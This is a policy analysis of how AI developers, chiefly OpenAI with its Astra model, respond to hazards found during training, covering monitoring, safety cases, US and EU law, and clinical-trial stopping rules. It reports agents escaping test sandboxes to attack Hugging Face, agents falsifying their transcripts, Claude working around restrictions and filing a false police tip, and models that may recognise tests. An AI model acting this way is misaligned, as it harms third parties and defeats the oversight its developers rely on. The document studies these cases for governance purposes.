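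A promise to monitor every run is therefore incomplete, because OpenAI could keep it while its monitors caught a shrinking share of violations. To prevent that, OpenAI would also have to test what share of staged violations the monitors catch and commit to stopping if that share fell too low.

### The finding on Astra

By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts set it to work on a well-protected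 browser and a well-protected operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, but the published examples are one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence, or it may have interpreted the definition cautiously.

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. To hinder criminals, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also screens conversations with separate programs and restricts accounts that it considers risky.

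To assess the danger from Astra itself, OpenAI built tests based on the July attack. They gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment where the models could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

Astra's result is encouraging, but by the same rule of three, the true rate could still be about 3% if there were 100 tests. Astra may also have recognised the trap. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already seen, so the test provides less evidence about other kinds of failure. OpenAI also added monitors to the public version that can stop a task automatically, so the company was not relying on good behaviour alone.

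Based on this evidence, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It planned to release Astra soon but to limit access to its most advanced hacking abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had done something similar with Project Glasswing, but OpenAI's plan would also give the public a restricted version of the same model. OpenAI named the model GPT-6 Astra, and by November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in public use.

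OpenAI had restarted the large RL run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It said its new requirements for the training environment were in place by then. OpenAI had written those requirements over the preceding weeks and also judged whether it met them.

### Safety cases for training

On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to start or continue an RL run. They go well beyond the Preparedness Framework, under which the company's duties begin when a model reaches a particular level of ability. The guidelines require the team in charge of any frontier RL run to argue in writing that the run is safe, whatever the model's score on a particular test. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

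The fullest description of the written argument is in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report by 卜. The argument covers how training will avoid encouraging bad behaviour and how the company will contain and monitor the model. For example, the team has to look for flawed tasks that reward cheating and check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. OpenAI also wants to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, which would help investigators if agents falsified their transcripts again.

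Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The argument next goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run.

Giving each reviewer a veto blocks more dangerous runs than a majority vote would, but it also blocks more safe ones. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each would object to 60% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. At least one reviewer would object to 94% of the dangerous runs and 27% of the safe ones. A majority would object to 65% of the dangerous runs and 3% of the safe ones. In practice the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they will often miss the same problem. The dissenting report should help, because it gives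 them a different view before they decide.

The veto is also a change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group explicitly cannot block a decision by withholding its agreement. It is unclear whether the chief executive could overrule a veto.

Some of the guidelines apply after a run has started. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training pauses automatically. In August, OpenAI had relied on staff to decide whether to pause. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety argument, such as a new security flaw. This is close to an if-then commitment for hazards that nobody has named, because the threshold is any discovery that the safety argument no longer holds.

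凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as generating training data or grading other models, because a fault found late in one model could already have spread to its successors. Leaders responsible for a training run would also be assessed on its safety in their performance reviews.

These procedures depend on people who are willing to object. Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Their letter gives only their side of the dismissals. They deny leaking information and say their dealings with outside organisations were within the norms of the time. But if they are right that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, the dissenting reports will be a weaker check than the written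 procedures suggest. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's public promise of September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Outside evaluators could write dissenting reports without fearing for a job at OpenAI.

### A second halt, and the return to training

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its newest models because of a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly, according to 凤凰网. At about the same time, the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a new model.

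OpenAI stopped again only a month after restarting its largest run under requirements it considered adequate. This could mean that the August requirements were too weak, or that the company had become quicker to stop. The reported reason was how agents had behaved, not a new level of ability under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI linked its return to frontier training to stronger barriers around the models, which it described on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built offline environments for training and testing, surrounded them with several layers of isolation, and had its strongest models attack these defenses. The models found ways out of hardened environments, new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. This time, OpenAI had instructed the models to look for the weaknesses that had mattered in July.

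Searching for holes this way is much better than waiting for an accident. But if the next model is more capable than the ones that did the searching, it may find a hole they missed. A developer would need to repeat the search with checkpoints of the new model throughout training.

By November OpenAI could also stop its models faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and that research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The 35 seconds starts when a person or an automatic rule orders the stop, so it doesn't replace the 30 minutes that staff had in August to investigate an alert.

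OpenAI does not appear to have finished rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It was revising the document in August and still working on its framework for training at the end of September. Since then it has described its practices in separate posts. Those posts are more detailed than the framework ever was, but they mostly report current practices, which the company could change without breaking a promise.

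### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI itself classified Astra as Critical, and a company may benefit from publicity about how powerful its models are, so independent tests are useful. Newton (2026) calls the leading developers "lousy messengers" on AI safety in the subtitle of *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, though he thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

The UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on December 1. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The first model to complete the institute's smaller,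 weakly defended network, Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute still believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results confirm the rating but not the decision to release. The public's safety from these abilities depends on how well the refusals, filters and access limits work, and the best published evidence on that is still largely OpenAI's own.

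### Did the commitment work?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI's framework worked as if-then commitments should. The company had named hacking as a danger years earlier and had defined a level that would require action during development. When its tests suggested that Astra might have reached that level, it announced this within a day, restricted work on the model and delayed the release. Unlike Anthropic's staff with Mythos Preview, OpenAI staff who wanted to slow Astra down could point to a written rule.

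A sceptic would reply that the framework only required OpenAI to halt until it had specified a Critical standard. On August 7 OpenAI had not published one, but it paused only some work on Astra and let the rest continue under security requirements that it was still developing. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and that the requirements existed by the time it did. That may satisfy the framework's wording. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and it instead set the standard when it already had a valuable model waiting for release. A company in that position has a strong incentive to choose a standard that it can meet quickly.

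In April 2025, OpenAI had already listed examples of safeguards that might be suitable at the High level, including restricted internet access, monitors that supervise agents, records that nobody can edit and deadlines for reviewing alerts. It had not settled which work the safeguards must cover, how quickly staff must respond or what results would be good enough. Those details mattered in July, when the monitoring left out an evaluation and an earlier alert did not stop the work.

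Although the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, the sceptic's better argument is that it did not cause the biggest changes. The two-week pause followed an attack by models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. The wider monitoring and the new barriers also owe a lot to that accident. Without it, OpenAI would have reached the Astra threshold in August with weaknesses it did not fully understand, and might have discovered them with a much more capable model.

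OpenAI could have done more of this work earlier. Anthropic's original policy required it to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, and a similar rule for safeguards would have suited OpenAI. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed a Critical standard by February 2026, when it released its first model with High hacking ability. That was six months before its announcement about Astra. The standard might still have failed to cover evaluations, but outsiders would have had six months to point that out. OpenAI would also have written the standard before it knew which model would have to meet it.

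## What the law requires when a risk is found after training starts

OpenAI could write its own safety standard for Astra in August 2026 because no law set one, although legislators had already begun to regulate the largest models. The European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice that explains how to comply with it, California has SB 53, and New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. All of them require developers to plan for severe risks and report certain incidents, but they are much vaguer about what a developer must do when an unexpected ability or tendency appears partway through training.

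| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| When the developer must reassess a model | When it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds | When its own framework requires it | When its own framework requires it |
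| What it must report | Serious incidents, such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
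| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

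### California and New York

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, which safeguards they apply and how they manage risks from using models internally. But developers choose the thresholds and safeguards themselves. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

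If a hazard appears midway through training, SB 53 mostly requires the developer to do what it promised in its framework. If a company promised to pause when a test shows a certain ability but continues training anyway, it has broken the law, and the state's attorney general can sue. If the framework doesn't mention the hazard, this part of the law doesn't require a pause.

This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can revise its framework after finding the hazard, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't drop a promise quietly.

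The law also covers only certain catastrophes. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't seem to cover a criminal who uses a model to hack a hospital and supervises each step. Yet Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview mainly because people might misuse its hacking ability.

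New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, after the legislature had brought it much closer to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk lists New York's shorter reporting deadline and lack of whistleblower protections among the main remaining differences. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, a broad power that California did not give its agency, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

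New York could use that power to specify what a developer must do when it discovers a risk late. A bill introduced in May, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would go further by requiring regulations by July 2028 that set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Both states' laws may face a federal challenge first. President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks these two could be prime targets.

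### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice places more requirements on developers during training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code applies only to companies that sign it. Other companies must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

Signatories to the Code must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for risks the Code doesn't name that could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

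This search continues while the model is in development. Each company sets trigger points, such as a given amount of compute or a stage of training, and runs at least light tests when a model reaches them. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. This condition is the closest that any of the three sets of rules comes to requiring a company to stop a training run over a hazard that nobody had named, although the company writes the criteria for what is acceptable.

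After release, the developer must keep its Model Report for the AI Office up to date. The report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer must reassess the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives examples, including further post-training that changes what a model can do, new uses that raise the risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

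The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. These deadlines apply to the first report, and the developer can add missing details later.

### What counts as foreseeable

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", and the RAISE Act uses the same words. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is a little wider. It covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so a harm that has already happened can count even if nobody could have predicted it.

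Some limit of this kind is reasonable. A company can't assess a danger that nobody has imagined, and fining it for that failure would do little for safety. But the limit may exclude the hazards that are hardest to plan for. Emergent misalignment, for example, surprised even the specialists Betley and colleagues polled. A developer that caused it by accident in 2024 could have argued persuasively that the risk was unforeseeable. By 2026 that argument would have been very weak, because *Nature* had published the result and other teams had reproduced it.

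Each published case extends what courts can expect of developers, but how far depends on how broadly a court describes the hazard. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and the exact chain of events matters less. Hardly anyone could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that did not exist. It was much easier to predict that models being tested for hacking might break out of the test environment. OpenAI had warned in its own framework in 2025 that such models might get past the barriers around them.

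A duty based on what people already know also gives developers a reason not to investigate their accidents and publish the results, because publishing makes the next accident foreseeable, while a more secretive company can plead ignorance. SB 53 does little to correct this. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. So other developers could learn about a new hazard many months late and without the details needed to check their own models for it.

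### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, asking a court to decide how much the company should have foreseen. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's poor security practices.

California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The second allegation is stronger because the alerts in May and June gave OpenAI evidence that models under test were reaching the open internet. Until then, the company could have called an escape a remote possibility.

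According to Smalley, Bonta bases his case on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, and he also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safeguards. He did not base the case on a breach of a safety framework. He wants the court to prohibit the practices, restore money that people lost and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the roughly 80 incidents the state mentions counted as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000. A court might count violations differently, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

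The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Smalley traces the number to what OpenAI officials told his office about losing control of agents during testing. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give details, so nobody outside the company can judge how many of the incidents were serious.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It cited its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also objected that the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified.

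That objection may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. It helps less on foreseeability, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that every major developer has identified. Its work after July is also weak evidence about what it should have done in June. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

### Incidents that may never reach a regulator

OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to California. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the company did not have to, because SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

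That summary leaves out one kind of incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt. In OpenAI's July test, some of the agents also falsified passages in their transcripts. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this test to elicit hacking.

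One could therefore argue that OpenAI owed the state a report, although the company might reply that the falsified passages were minor and did not increase any catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't tell whether it filed one. A spokesperson said only that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but thinks there is more work to do.

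Less dramatic incidents may go unnoticed for months. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

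In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Neither California's 15-day reporting deadline nor New York's 72-hour one would have helped, though both are much shorter than two months. The false tip was probably not a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and did not subvert Anthropic's monitoring. Even for an incident that qualifies, California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers it, so a company with poor monitoring could find an incident after two months, report it two weeks later and still comply.

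New York's rule is slightly stricter, because the 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company therefore couldn't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion, but the rule doesn't require anyone to look for incidents. A deadline for detection would be harder to enforce, although a regulator could check how quickly a company notices staged incidents.

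LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also finds the consequences of filing a report uncertain, and doubts whether the public will have access to company reports. In the Philadelphia case, the police who ran the website most needed to know, but SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim.

### Models that are never released

Many late hazards appear in models that only the developer's staff can use, and SB 53 partly covers these models. It defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, regardless of who has access, so the duties to follow a framework and report critical incidents apply to a research model that is large enough. The developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes the model available for others to use.

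Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. A company could use a model internally for six weeks, as happened with Mythos Preview, between two summaries. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

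The European rules are less clear. Delaney and colleagues find that the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use. But the Code defines "use" to include use by the developer, and signatories must tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. The Code therefore seems to cover some internal work, but it may not cover a research model unconnected to anything sold in Europe.

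OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to show how its practices meet these laws. It serves as the company's official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework required by the EU Code. It doesn't mention the RAISE Act. It covers large models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models used internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. It doesn't specify which cases.

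The document has three tiers of hacking ability, and the top two closely match the High and Critical levels in the older Preparedness Framework. Its tiers for loss of control are more relevant to late hazards, because they include whether a model can deceive people and evade monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The tiers describe what a model can do, so a model that could evade its monitors but never tried would be in the same tier as one that did so every day.

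When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The distinction between the two documents matters because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its official framework, and OpenAI chose the new document as that framework. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework. The new document lets OpenAI approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, and explicitly rules out only deployment when the risk is too high.

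California might still be able to act if OpenAI broke the older promise, because SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But the state would have to show that the statement was misleading, and the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. It would be simpler to show that OpenAI had broken a promise in its official framework.

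When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it commits to recording its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which those reasons might no longer hold. This provision could help with hazards found late. If one of those conditions arose midway through later training, staff would have a written reason to reopen the decision, although the record would not cover conditions that no one foresaw.

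### Proposals to govern training itself

By late 2026, some developers wanted shared rules about the pace of training as well as its safety. In November, Amodei outlined federal-style legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. He presented Anthropic's six-week delay as one of the voluntary first steps.

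The embedded evaluators may be the most useful of these for unexpected hazards, because a person with access similar to an employee's can notice hazards that no threshold describes. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. But advocating access is weaker than requiring it, and access alone doesn't settle what happens when an evaluator wants to stop a training run and the company disagrees. For example, METR could dispute an Anthropic risk rating but couldn't delay anything.

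A legal limit on the speed of AI progress would not depend on naming hazards, but a court would need a way to measure that speed. Anthropic set a threshold of a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which proved too hard to measure precisely, and a legal limit would face the same problem. The company subject to the limit would also hold most of the evidence.

Pachocki, at OpenAI, would base shared thresholds on pretraining loss instead. Loss is easier to measure than the speed of research, but companies would have to calculate it in the same way. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 0.19 per character. One splits text into tokens of four characters on average, and the other into tokens of five. Their losses per token would be 0.76 and 0.95, so a rule against going below 0.80 per token would stop only the first. Regulators could avoid this by measuring loss per character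 on a common sample of text, but somebody would have to keep that sample out of every company's training data.

Anthropic has made the more basic criticism that loss leaves out reinforcement learning (RL). A regulator could limit RL compute too, but the July attack came from models in a test, after much of their training was over.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had raised a similar objection when he vetoed Wiener's earlier safety bill, arguing that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Small models can also be dangerous, and the model that sent a false murder tip to the police came from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

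International agreement is another difficulty, because a limit in one country may give developers elsewhere time to catch up. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could spread a warning much faster than California's annual summaries, if the developer has noticed the incident and told its own government.

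## Stopping rules in clinical trials and virus research

AI laws mostly hold developers to rules they write themselves. Medical researchers also write the stopping rules for their own trials, but they publish their plans before the first patient enrols, and people outside the trial team monitor the results. Virus researchers have worked under stopping rules too, including one that a US funder attached to a grant in 2016. In both fields, researchers commit to rules before they know the results and must still deal with unexpected harm.

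### Plans and monitoring boards

Pre-registration means recording a trial's plan in a public registry before the trial begins. The plan names the main outcome, such as deaths within 28 days, and the number of patients. This makes it harder for researchers to pick a flattering outcome afterwards. By convention, researchers call a difference between treatments significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes for a treatment that did nothing, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials not registered in advance.

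A small independent board monitors a clinical trial's results as they come in. *Improving outcomes in adult patients who self-harm*, the plan for a trial of a brief therapy, describes a board with a statistician, a mental health practitioner and a representative of people who use such services.

Usually only the board sees the interim results. If doctors knew that one treatment was doing better, they might stop offering the other, and the investigators might change the plan to get the answer they wanted. In ART, a trial of a more forceful way of ventilating patients with severe lung failure, an independent statistician sent the board results when the trial was about one-third and two-thirds complete. Under the *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* trial, the investigators would learn of these results only if the treatment looked clearly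 harmful.

Boards mostly advise. In a trial of emergency defibrillation, *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, the lead investigator makes the final decision on stopping after discussing it with the board. Even if an investigator wants to continue, an ethics committee can withdraw its approval, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a drug trial.

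### Why repeated looks need stricter limits

The more often a board checks a trial's data, the more likely it is to see a false positive. Suppose it checks five times at equal intervals and stops the trial if the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. If the treatment does nothing, the board has about a 14% chance of stopping the trial by mistake. This is lower than the 23% chance of a false positive in five separate experiments (1 − 0.95^5) because each check includes the patients from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

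A/B tests of products have the same problem. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations in which the false-alarm rate rose above 8% with two looks at the data and to about 11% with four.

Statisticians correct for this with stopping boundaries, which are stricter limits that keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. They divide the difference between the groups by its standard error, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, and call the result z. In a trial with a single look, z has to pass 1.96. Under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the limit falls with the square root of the amount of data, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out. For look number k out of five, it is

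z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

The constant 2.04 is the value that brings the overall false-alarm rate to 5%.

| Look | Share of the data | Limit for z | How often a useless treatment would pass this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 time in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | About 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | About 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | About 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | About 1 in 24 |

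At the first look, the board would stop only if the difference were more than four and a half times its standard error. The threshold falls to a little over three standard errors at the second look, a little over two and a half at the third, and about two and a quarter at the fourth. At the end it is just over two, barely stricter than the ordinary 1.96, so the researchers lose very little by having looked early.

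*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes two stopping boundaries for a trial with five looks at the data. The Pocock boundary requires the same strength of evidence at each look, a result that chance would produce less than about 1.6% of the time. The Peto boundary sets that figure at 0.1% for the first four looks and the usual 5% for the last. Researchers have to specify the boundary before the trial starts, since otherwise they could pick whichever one gave the answer they preferred.

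All these limits are mainly meant to keep doctors from adopting a treatment after a lucky start, so they are a poor model for catching harm early. A trial large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the O'Brien–Fleming limit at the first of five looks. If the effect were extra deaths, a board using this limit would almost certainly let the trial continue after that look.

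Researchers therefore often set a separate limit for harm, though they disagree on how strict it should be. The defibrillation trial required a result that chance would produce less than 0.05% of the time. ART used a looser threshold of 1%, about 20 times the O'Brien–Fleming threshold at the first of three analyses.

Even ART's limit did not stop the trial. In the results published in *JAMA* in 2017, 55.3% of the patients on the forceful ventilation had died within 28 days, against 49.3% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The treatment was probably harmful and may have killed around 30 of the roughly 500 people who received it, but even the final evidence was too weak to meet the 1% criterion.

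### Harms that no boundary covers

A boundary applies to an outcome that the researchers chose in advance. Boards also review individual injuries, and they can recommend stopping without a boundary. The self-harm trial, for example, has no formal stopping criteria. Its board knows which patients received the treatment and sees how severe each injury was, whether anyone expected it, and whether the treatment could have caused it.

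Other plans allow for surprises more explicitly. *Effectiveness and acceptability of two insertable device models for non-surgical management*, the plan for a trial of devices to manage a childbirth injury, tells reviewers to consider "both anticipated and unanticipated adverse events". The *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, which involves extremely premature babies, lets the board ask for more data and decide alone when to review the data again. These powers are valuable after a strange injury, because a single case rarely shows whether the treatment was responsible.

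Sometimes a single case is enough to stop a trial. In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were testing fialuridine, a drug for chronic hepatitis B. Four-week courses had looked promising, so they gave it to 15 patients for a planned 24 weeks. In the 13th week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The trial had no untreated group and was far too small for a statistical boundary to be much use, but the researchers ended it at once and took everyone off the drug. McKenzie and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995 that seven patients became severely ill even though treatment had stopped. Five died, and two survived with liver transplants. Stopping immediately was right, but it came too late for these patients because the damage had built up before anyone could see it.

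A surprise may also lead researchers to change a trial instead of ending it. They record the change as a protocol amendment, a dated written revision of the plan. The defibrillation researchers had to notify the ambulance services, ethics boards and trial registries of any amendment. Public registries keep the earlier versions of an entry, so a reader can see what changed and when. US rules generally require an ethics board to approve an amendment first, including one that loosens safeguards, but researchers may make a change without waiting if it protects patients from an immediate hazard.

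### The EcoHealth clause

In May 2014, NIAID, the part of NIH that funds infectious disease research, gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a five-year grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China to do part of the work. That October, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make certain viruses more dangerous.

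In 2016 NIAID asked whether EcoHealth's plans fell under the pause. EcoHealth thought it highly unlikely that its altered viruses would cause disease, but it offered to stop and report if any of them grew beyond certain benchmarks, according to the US health department's *Action Referral Memorandum* (HHS, 2025). NIAID let the work go ahead but set a limit. If an altered virus grew more than ten times (1 log) better than its parent, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

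As an if-then commitment, this was well made. It had a numerical threshold and an automatic response, and nobody had to predict which virus would turn out to be dangerous. But the rule did not survive intact from one award notice to the next:

| Award notice | What it required if a virus passed the limit |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | Stop all experiments with the virus and report the data |
| May 2017 | Nothing, because NIH left the clause out by mistake |
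| June 2018 | Notify NIAID immediately; further research might need a review |
| July 2019 | Nothing, because NIAID judged that the newly proposed work did not need the clause |

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. NIH concluded that the report described viral growth above the limit. According to PolitiFact, the altered virus reached 1,000 to 10,000 times the level of its parent, which was far above the limit. In a letter to Congress, NIH (2021) called the result unexpected and wrote that EcoHealth had "failed to report this finding right away". NIH also explained in the letter that the viruses in the study were too genetically distant from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

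EcoHealth disputed the finding. It said that the data came from an experiment it had already reported in April 2018, and that this experiment had not passed the limit. Its reasons were that the Wuhan institute measured growth imprecisely, that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment, and that there were too few mice for a reliable result.

Select Subcommittee Democrats, who examined the case in Congress, were unconvinced, partly because the clause made no exception for any of these things. They thought future grant holders could escape such a rule by measuring badly or keeping their experiments small. NIAID's own staff, though, agreed with EcoHealth that a temporary difference did not count. A NIAID official told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024) that, as far as he remembered, neither side had thought the 2018 results passed the limit. But Ralph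 Baric, the virologist who had first proposed the tenfold rule for a grant of his own, testified that he would have stopped at once.

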